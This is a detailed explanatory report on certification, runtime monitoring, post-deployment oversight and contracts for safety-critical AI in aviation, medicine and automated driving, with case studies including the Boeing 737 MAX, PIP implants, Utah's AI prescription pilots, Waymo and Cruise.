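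The first proposal does not cover Level 3, prevents safety-related systems from learning in operation, and initially limits how critical an AI function may be. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a draft concept paper that explores Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and facts). Comments closed on 12 August. EASA's questions for regulators about Level 3 include who remains responsible for a decision when no person makes it.

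The industry standard meant to explain how to meet the objectives is also unfinished. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation, is writing it with its American counterpart SAE International, under the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with publication due by 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. After publication, each authority must still decide whether to accept the standard as a way of showing compliance.

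### How much a certified monitor is worth

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published a runtime assurance standard for uncrewed aircraft, F3269, in 2017 and extended it to aircraft systems in general in 2021. The standard covers the same four-part architecture that Brat and Pai describe, but does not specify what the monitor should measure or where its thresholds should lie, because these depend on the aircraft and its use.

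Certification rules determine how far such a monitor lowers the burden on the function it guards. ARP4754, SAE's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, allows a reduction if a catastrophe would require errors in two independent parts. One part can then be at level A and the other as low as level C, or both can be at level B. A level A monitor could therefore bring the runway finder's network down from A to C, but level C still includes the low-level requirements that a network lacks. This fits NASA's principle that a monitor does not remove the duty to assure the main function. Without an accepted standard for learning assurance, the monitor reduces the obstacle to certifying the network but does not remove it.

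The monitor also needs an independent source of position, which is hard to provide. It could compare the network's position estimate with satellite navigation, but if the satellite signal is accurate enough to check the camera, the pilots could follow the signal instead. The camera is most valuable when the signal is jammed or missing, and the monitor then has nothing to compare the estimate with. Runtime assurance lowers the certification burden most for functions such as route planning or fuel-efficient steering, because a simple system can check their results without doing the same job.

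### An assurance case and its defeaters

The developer has to combine proofs, tests and monitoring plans into one argument that an assessor can challenge. A small part of the assurance case for the driverless shuttle might look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within its operational domain, the shuttle stops before it reaches any stationary obstacle that its lidar can detect |
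| Argument | The monitor hands control to the brakes while the stopping distance is still shorter than the distance to the obstacle |
| Evidence | A proof of the switching rule, and 200 braking tests that all reached at least 4 m/s² |
| Possible defeater | All the tests took place on dry asphalt, and a wet road may allow only 2 m/s² |
| Response | Limit the speed to 7.4 m/s on wet roads, and add a claim that the shuttle reliably detects them |

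A defeater is a reason the claim might be false even though the evidence is sound. The response here preserves the original claim but adds a new one that needs its own evidence. A second defeater might be that 200 successful tests show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the brakes fall short less than 1.5 percent of the time.

An assurance case is only as reliable as the effort made to find flaws in it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the type the year before, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades and treated the safety case as paperwork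 to confirm this, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not stop them.

Bloomfield and Rushby want assurance cases in which the developer has actively searched for defeaters and answered every credible one. They argue that doing this for a critical component requires a nearly complete understanding of how it behaves, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore favour a "dependability" approach over a "trustworthy" approach that tries to assure the learned component itself. The dependability approach trusts that component as little as possible and surrounds it with simpler guards, some of them conventional and highly assured.

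By this division, EASA's learning assurance belongs to the first approach and its safety risk mitigation to the second. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems need both, since a guard for a self-driving car has to perceive other road users and may need machine learning to do it. For such guards, they suggest dividing the operational domain into small pieces that are simple enough to test perception thoroughly in each. The shuttle might have one set of evidence for an empty bus lane and another for the market square. Bloomfield and Rushby's case for dependability is persuasive at the failure rates aviation requires, because nobody has shown how learning assurance alone could support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. For a Level 1 display with a minor or major hazard, learning assurance could reasonably provide much more of the evidence for safety.

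### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

Certification can also fail when the technology is conventional. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. MCAS took its reading from one sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

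The error began when Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as a major hazard in normal flight, assuming that pilots would recognise it and respond within about four seconds. The US House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic. If Boeing had rated the hazard catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited a design that depended on one sensor. Boeing later increased the movement that MCAS could command in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA was not adequately aware of how MCAS worked.

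Boeing employees did much of the checking. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to make certification findings on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer still pays them. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 percent of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. In an internal Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

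Delegation makes sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the FAA could not hire enough people to replace them. Congress therefore kept it but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must approve each new manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with that employee's work. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates findings on a novel safety-critical feature. This last reform is directly relevant to Level 1 and Level 2 systems, because their hazard class often depends on a person noticing an error in time.

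Regulators had the power to revoke the Boeing 737 MAX's permission to fly, but they used it late. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared one. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and EASA followed a day later. The FAA grounded it the day after that and kept the order in place for 20 months.

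In January 2021, Boeing also agreed to pay more than 2.5 billion dollars to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Most of this was compensation for airlines, and 500 million dollars went to the victims' families. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, after the government and Boeing reached a new agreement. The FAA, as the certifier, is much harder to hold liable. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that people cannot sue the US government over how the FAA chooses to check a manufacturer's compliance.

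### PIP breast implants and the certifier's liability

Europe uses a different model for medical devices. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body, usually a private company that a government has authorised to assess devices. The French firm Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's quality system for breast implants from 1997. In March 2010 French inspectors found that PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. PIP went into liquidation, and a French court sent its founder to prison for fraud.

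TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times in ten years and announced every visit, so PIP had time to hide what it was doing. Comparing PIP's purchases of medical gel with its output of implants might have exposed the fraud, but TÜV Rheinland did not examine those records.

After PIP went bankrupt, patients sought compensation from its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued for 40,000 euros in the German courts, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body. The court ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. However, if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court added that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients, but that national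 law determines when a failure entitles patients to damages.

National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In February 2020, the same court held in a health insurer's case that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients, and it returned the case to a lower court to examine what TÜV Rheinland had done. In France, appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found in 2021 that the company had been negligent. These rulings mean a certifier could be held liable, but they came more than ten years after the discovery. They also depended on what TÜV Rheinland should have noticed, so a narrow duty to check would have protected it.

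The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 widened that duty. It required unannounced audits at least once every five years, tests of samples, and stricter government supervision of notified bodies. Manufacturers still choose and pay the notified body that assesses them.

The same weakness could affect an AI system whose developer chooses which data to show the assessor. If the shuttle's developer picks the test streets in advance, it can tune the model to them. An assessor is more likely to find a problem by choosing the route on the day and comparing the number of recorded emergency stops with the vehicles' brake data.

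### Private accreditation and the assessor's independence

Hospitals in the United States are turning to private bodies to assess their use of AI. In 2025 URAC, a non-profit healthcare accreditor, introduced an accreditation with separate tracks for organisations that develop AI and those that use it. That September the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, bias, staff training, monitoring after deployment and confidential reporting of safety events. The two organisations also said a voluntary certification would follow.

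These schemes can lead hospitals to set up committees and monitoring they would otherwise lack, but they provide weaker accountability than aviation certification. The organisation being assessed applies and pays, and the accreditor cannot stop a hospital from using the software by withdrawing approval. The Joint Commission's general hospital accreditation has more force because Medicare, the federal insurance programme, accepts it as evidence that a hospital meets the conditions for payment. A voluntary AI certificate would have similar force if Medicare, insurers or large buyers required it.

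Two papers from 2022 set out what independent assessment of AI would need. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji, Xu and colleagues, proposes legal access to systems for outside auditors, accreditation of the auditors and a national body to oversee them. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, adds that audits should follow clearly defined standards, that the main findings should be public, and that people a system may harm should take part. If findings stay private, a developer can commission several assessments and show only the best one.

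The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own environmental auditors, who reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles when 59 percent did. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors…* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants reduced their emissions.

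The experiment tested these changes together, so it cannot show how much payment alone contributed. Measurements are also easier to repeat for a chimney than for a neural network, because two competent assessors may disagree about whether the network's training data represent the operational domain. But assigning assessors at random and paying them from a common fund would work for assessing AI as well as pollution. Repeat checks would also be possible if developers had to preserve each certified version of a model and the data used to test it.

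## Approval that depends on behaviour in service

Certification describes a system as it was when the assessors examined it. After a driverless shuttle is certified, its software and route may change, and its brakes may wear over the winter. Regulators can account for such changes by letting the operator keep its permission only while evidence from use supports it.

Approval that depends on behaviour in service requires an indicator that someone measures, a threshold at which someone must act, a duty to report, and an authority that can restrict, suspend or recall the system. The authority also has to be willing to act in time, which the FAA was not after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash.

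### Indicators taken from the assurance case

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, which the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020. It asks developers to write an assurance case and attach "safety performance indicators" to its claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the evidence no longer supports the claim, and the developer has to change the vehicle or the argument. For the shuttle, the list might begin like this:

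| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes reach 4 m/s² on a dry road | Deceleration in every emergency stop | One stop below 4 m/s² | Take that shuttle out of service |
| The shuttle recognises wet roads | Stops where tyre grip contradicts the detected road condition | 1 in 1,000 stops | Limit the whole fleet to 7.4 m/s |
| The learned model rarely needs rescuing | Takeovers by the backup | 20 a week across the fleet | Investigate, and stop releasing new software |

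The first threshold is simple because one weak stop is enough to disprove the claim. The third is harder to set because the number of takeovers varies by chance from week to week. If a fleet normally has 10 takeovers a week and they are independent, a threshold of 15 would raise a false alarm about every 12 weeks, while a threshold of 20 would do so about once in five and a half years. But if the true rate doubled to 20 a week, the count would reach the higher threshold in only about half of weeks, so the operator might need two or three weeks to notice.

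Indicators like these can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. But the developer chooses them, and UL 4600 has no legal force of its own, so a regulator or a customer has to make the thresholds binding. They should preferably do this before the shuttle enters service, because an operator that has just crossed a threshold has an incentive to argue that the threshold was too strict.

### Changing a medical model after clearance

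A hospital model that has drifted needs retraining, but retraining produces a model that nobody has approved. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This requirement can discourage manufacturers from correcting a model that has got worse.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application and can later make the changes the plan covers without submitting a new application. The plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The FDA reissued its guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined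 Change Control Plan* (2025).

A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises as the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. For software that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, they might contain the following:

1. **Modifications.** The manufacturer may retrain the model on images from new types of scanner to reduce false alarms. The purpose of the software and the patients it serves stay the same.
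2. **Method.** The manufacturer states where new images will come from, how it will keep test images out of the training data, and how hospitals will receive the update or return to the old version. The new model must find at least 92 percent of collapsed lungs, with 95 percent confidence, both overall and on each type of scanner.
3. **Impact.** Fewer false alarms could mean more missed cases, especially small ones, so the manufacturer explains how its tests would reveal this.

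Suppose the retrained model finds 475 of 500 collapsed lungs in the test images. That is 95 percent, with a lower confidence limit of about 93 percent, so the model passes overall. On a new scanner it finds 95 of 100, also 95 percent, but the lower confidence limit is only about 89 percent, which is too low to pass. The manufacturer must collect more images from that scanner or leave the old version running on it.

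The approval covers only what the plan describes. If the manufacturer wants the software to detect tuberculosis as well, or to dismiss normal X-rays without a radiologist, it has to apply again. It also can't rely on the plan if it skips the agreed tests or if the new model fails them. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance also includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission, and obligations on labelling and quality systems.

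This is a sensible way to treat retraining, because any argument about acceptance tests happens before the manufacturer knows the results. However, a plan only permits updates, so a manufacturer can hold one and never check whether its model has become worse.

### What the FDA learns from devices in use

The FDA has moved more slowly on that second problem. In draft guidance of January 2025, it recommended that applicants describe how they would monitor an AI device's performance after release. In September 2025, it asked the public which measurements to use, what should trigger a response, and how hospitals and manufacturers should divide the work. Neither document created a duty, and FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers even when final.

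Most of the binding duties are older and apply to devices in general. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days, and the FDA can order surveillance of some higher-risk devices. These rules work best when a device visibly breaks. If the X-ray software misses a collapsed lung, the hospital may blame a difficult image and report nothing.

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the public summaries of 692 AI devices. Only 9 percent mentioned a prospective study to follow the device after release. Some manufacturers may monitor their products without saying so in these summaries, but a hospital choosing between two products can't tell which manufacturers do.

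Recalls provide some evidence of what goes wrong. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Patel and colleagues counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43 percent came within a year of authorisation. Faults that appear so early were probably present from the start, so better testing before release might have found many of them. Recall records reveal much less about slow drift. The 94 percent of devices with no recall may work well, or nobody may have compared their results with the right answers.

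### Utah's staged approval of AI prescriptions

In a Utah pilot programme, the number of patients treated determines how closely physicians supervise an AI system. Adults with acne complete a questionnaire and scan their faces in Nolla Health's app, which can then issue a first prescription for a topical treatment from a fixed list, without an office visit. The app does not prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne.

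*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. Other accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), quoting the company, reports that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage and that the last stage uses a 10 percent sample each month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews in the third.

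To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

How much can these reviews reveal? Suppose the app makes a serious mistake at some fixed rate, such as prescribing a retinoid cream to someone who is pregnant. If each patient gets one prescription and the physician recognises every mistake, the chance of seeing at least one is:

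| True rate of serious mistakes | Among 100 patients | Among 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The early stages are therefore good at exposing a system that is plainly not ready. The agreement target helps with this too, since an app that agreed with physicians only 90 percent of the time would have about a 6 percent chance of reaching 95 out of 100. But the target counts a trivial disagreement about the strength of a cream the same as a dangerous one. The rule about serious adverse events partly makes up for this.

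In the last stage, physicians read only a 10 percent sample of prescriptions. If the app issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 5 contained serious mistakes, the sample would have a 41 percent chance of including at least one of them. A systematic fault is easier to find. If a software update led to 30 wrong prescriptions in the same month, the chance of including at least one would be 96 percent, although a physician who saw only two or three might not recognise a pattern.

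Larger samples would still miss some errors. The reviewing physician sees the same photographs and answers as the app, so a patient's false answer can mislead both. A review of issued prescriptions also leaves out people whom the app wrongly turned away. Nolla's physicians do review every case with an escalation or a side effect, which helps catch rare harms, but only if patients report them. This protection seems reasonable for acne creams. A drug that could kill one patient in 10,000 would need fixed checks before every prescription.

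Utah has set stricter conditions for riskier medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's system must pass any patient with signs of suicidality or mania to a clinician, and it needs more than 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000. That allows at most 4 disagreements in the first group and 9 in the second.

Utah has already faced a request to stop another pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for its immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, and that without one patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026),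 because a physician was still approving every renewal. It added that it received detailed monthly reports and could change or cancel the pilot. In data summarised by the law firm Hooper Lundy, no reported incident was rated above "minor-to-moderate" risk.

The officials' answer is convincing for the first phase but applies less to the later phases, when physicians will see a renewal only after the AI has issued it, or not at all. The board can only advise, so the department that set up the programme still makes the decision.

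Nolla's permission is also narrower than full approval. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for 12 months, explicitly does not endorse the technology, and makes the company fully responsible for monitoring it. A state cannot waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA permission.

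### Crash reports and recalls on US roads

US federal law lets car manufacturers certify their own vehicles. No federal authority approves an automated driving system before it goes on the road, so there is no federal approval to withdraw. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) instead relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. Some states, including California, also require permits.

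NHTSA sets out the current reporting duties in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). These duties apply to companies named in its order if the automated system was on during the crash or within the 30 seconds before it. A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle had to be towed away.

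Less serious crashes of automated vehicles go into a monthly report. These include crashes with expected damage of more than $1,000, and crashes with less damage if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck something. NHTSA wants to leave out most cases where another driver bumps into a stationary robotaxi.

In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form and asked for three more years of approval to collect the reports. It also plans to turn the order into a regulation. It rejected requests to include near-misses, because reporting them would increase the burden on companies. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes a wider trend towards lighter regulation. In January, for example, NHTSA asked which vehicle standards no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose.

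A recall of Waymo's robotaxis shows what crash reports can miss. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, including at least five times after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked the company to avoid the areas around schools at the start and end of the day until it had solved the problem, but Waymo kept operating.

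In December 2025 Waymo recalled just over 3,000 vehicles. None had to be brought back, because the company had already sent them the new software. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot impose penalties, opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

Passing a school bus without hitting anyone is not a crash, so the reporting order does not cover it. NHTSA had to rely on a bystander's video and the cameras on school buses. Excluding near-misses saves companies work, but a safety performance indicator for illegal passes could have alerted Waymo and NHTSA after the first few. In this case, that early warning seems more valuable than the work saved.

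### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, according to Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. In response, the car pulled over, dragging the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

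Pulling over was the car's safe fallback, as braking is the shuttle's. Pulling over is normally a good response to a minor collision because it clears the road, but in this case it would have been much safer for the car to stay where it first stopped.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met officials from the city, the state and NHTSA. They planned to show the full video instead of describing the dragging. In several meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody described what it showed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and hostility to regulators. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA and out of what it told journalists about the human driver's role.

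The California Department of Motor Vehicles said that it learned of the manoeuvre from another agency. On 24 October it immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The same day, the state's Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

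The financial penalties came later:

| Authority | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report meant to influence a federal investigation |

The last penalty was part of an agreement under which prosecutors would drop the criminal charge if Cruise met certain conditions for three years. The penalties totalled about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

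The suspension was clearly the stronger sanction. It took effect within hours, whereas the first fine took eight months and was tiny in comparison. California also did not have to prove first that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers, because its permit rules let it stop the company simply for failing to provide reliable information. Such a rule seems right for any system of continuing approval, since the regulator can't set a threshold on facts that the operator withholds.

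### New rules for automated vehicles in Europe and beyond

Other jurisdictions are building these conditions into the approval itself. In June 2026 a United Nations forum voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under these rules, an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, monitor and report how its vehicles perform in use, and fit them with a recorder for safety-relevant data.

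The forum chose this approach over a fixed driving test. A meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service reporting than on pass/fail criteria. This accounts for the limits of testing, but leaves much to the judgement of each approval authority.

The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. One, not yet in force, is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It should therefore take effect at the end of January 2027, although UN News expected this to happen in about a month. The other version is for countries such as the United States, which must each decide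 how much of it to put into national law, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains.

Governments and engineers are already discussing gaps in the reporting rules. In April 2026 the engineering organisation SAE commented on the rules for a vehicle that enters its fallback state, in a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The manufacturer must report a failure to reach that state when it is needed. But SAE pointed out that the text required no report if the vehicle reached it and stopped in an unsafe place, or if a conflict occurred on the way. The Cruise car did reach the side of the road. Its collision would have been reportable because of the injury, but the same manoeuvre might not have been if nobody had been hurt.

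In October 2026 the European Commission proposed further amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They include measurable criteria for classifying incidents and a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. The recovery plan matters because one faulty update can reach every vehicle overnight. The European Union also has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, which already provide for manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use to the authorities.

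The UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, gives the government the widest range of powers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the government must monitor whether these vehicles drive as safely as careful and competent human drivers. If a vehicle breaks traffic rules or its company fails to meet its obligations, officials can demand information, order corrective action, impose fines, or change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

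The Act also makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold relevant facts, and senior managers can be personally liable. This provision is meant to deter conduct like Cruise's in October 2023. But most of these powers are not yet in use. The authorisation system needs detailed regulations, and the government aims to complete it in the second half of 2027.

### Monitoring and incident reports under the EU AI Act

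The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies similar ideas across many sectors. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk AI system must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, even if nobody complains.

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it finds a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

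The two articles have limited effect in the industries discussed here. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they do not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which remain under their own sectoral laws. Makers of AI medical devices would report most injuries under the existing device rules and use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems.

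### Whether anyone meets the duties

The health service in England has had binding safety duties for digital tools for years, but until recently nobody knew how many organisations complied with them. Two standards require the manufacturer to assess the clinical risks of its product and each hospital or other organisation to assess the risks of using that product in its own setting. An organisation may not deploy a tool without both assessments.

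For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 National Health Service (NHS) organisations in early 2025. Of these, 147 supplied usable compliance data on 9,292 deployments of digital tools. Only 17.3 percent of these deployments had both assessments, and 70.1 percent had no documented assessment.

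A different figure, 25.6 percent, has circulated more widely. *Accountability Is A Design Property* (Cockburn, 2026), an article for the trade association techUK, gives it as the share of technologies that were fully assured. In the study, it is the share of tools with both assessments at the median organisation. The rate across all deployments is lower because organisations with many tools tended to have both assessments for a smaller share of them.

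The study includes digital tools of every kind, so it doesn't give a separate rate for AI. A missing document doesn't prove that a tool is dangerous, and some hospitals may have assessed the risks without recording the assessment properly. But errors in these tools can harm patients. An error in QRISK2, a calculator doctors use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke, forced clinicians to review patients it had scored wrongly over seven years.

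The most likely explanation is that nobody checks. Oskrochi and colleagues found no central mechanism for monitoring compliance, and according to a follow-up study reported by the BMJ Group, the NHS does not routinely monitor or enforce the standards. A hospital that ignores the standards saves staff time and usually faces no consequences, at least until a patient is harmed.

Cockburn suggests that regulators could treat missing evidence as a presumption against the operator or supplier. If they did this across the whole NHS at once, the presumption would apply to about 70 percent of the deployments, and hospitals could not suddenly switch all of them off. A regulator could start with the tools that influence diagnosis or treatment, require organisations to file both assessments in a central register, and bar them from using unregistered tools after a set date.

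## Contracts between suppliers and operators

A hospital or bus company can refuse to buy an AI system until the supplier promises in writing to provide safety evidence, even if no regulator has demanded it. If the supplier breaks that promise, the buyer can claim a remedy without showing that anyone broke a regulation.

A good contract contains everything that enforceable accountability requires, including a named responsible party and a consequence for breach. But AI suppliers' standard terms often omit the parts that operators of safety-critical equipment need most.

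### From a technical limit to a remedy

Suppose a town's bus company leases the driverless shuttle from its developer for €240,000 a year, or €20,000 a month. A promise that the shuttle is "safe" would be nearly useless, because the two sides could argue forever about what it meant. The contract could instead take measurable limits from the assurance case and attach a consequence to each:

| Clause | Possible wording | Consequence |
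|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | Mapped town streets, at up to 10 m/s | The warranty does not cover driving elsewhere |
| Performance warranty | At most 2 emergency stops per 1,000 km within the domain, measured monthly | The supplier refunds 5% of the monthly fee for each full stop per 1,000 km above the limit, and corrects the fault |
| Monitoring and data | The operator receives the complete log of every stop within 24 hours | A gap in the log counts as a stop |
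| Model changes | 30 days' notice, with a test version | The operator may keep the old version |
| Audit | An independent engineer may inspect the logs and repeat the braking tests | The supplier pays for any audit that finds a breach |
| Suspension | The operator may halt the service if it has reasonable doubts about safety | The operator pays no fee if the doubts prove justified |
| Indemnity | The supplier covers claims by other people that result from a defect in the shuttle | The operator recovers what it had to pay |
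| Liability cap | The supplier pays no more than one year's fee in total | The operator bears the rest |
| Subcontractors | The supplier obtains matching duties from the companies that supply its models | The supplier answers for their failures as if they were its own |

Because the refund is agreed in advance, the operator does not have to prove what a needless emergency stop cost it. Proving that could be difficult when the effects are a few late passengers and perhaps one or two who stopped using the service.

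A warranty can also encourage the wrong repair. The developer could halve the number of emergency stops by making the monitor less sensitive, which would satisfy the warranty and endanger pedestrians. The contract should therefore add a requirement that discourages this, for example that every emergency stop must end at least 1 m short of the obstacle.

### Nine emergency stops

After the first month, the log shows the following:

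| Conditions | Distance | Emergency stops | Stops per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2,000 km | 4 | 2.0 |
| Heavy rain | 200 km | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 2,200 km | 9 | 4.1 |

If the operational domain excludes heavy rain, only the dry kilometres count, so the rate is exactly 2.0, the warranty holds and the supplier owes nothing. If the domain includes heavy rain, the rate is 4.1, and the supplier is in breach and must refund €2,000 and correct the fault. The wording in the table, "mapped town streets, at up to 10 m/s", does not mention rain, so the parties are likely to dispute which rate applies.

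If the parties add the words "except in heavy rain", they also need to agree on a threshold, such as 4 mm an hour, and an instrument to measure it. A weather station that reports hourly averages could miss a ten-minute cloudburst over the market square. If that moved a single stop from the rain column to the dry one, the dry rate would rise to about 2.5 and the supplier would be in breach.

Whoever controls the log can also influence the result. If the supplier's software classifies emergency stops and labels two of the dry ones "precautionary braking", the dry rate falls to 1.0. A better definition uses events both sides can check, such as every time the backup function took over. The operator should receive the raw record as well as the supplier's monthly summary.

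Excluding rain also leaves open why the shuttle drove 200 km in it. If the operator sent it out when heavy rain was forecast, the operator broke the contract and may lose the indemnity for anything that happened on those trips. If the shuttle was supposed to recognise heavy rain and stop by itself, the supplier failed in a different duty, which the warranty on emergency stops does not cover. A careful operator would ask for a separate warranty that the shuttle detects when it is leaving its domain.

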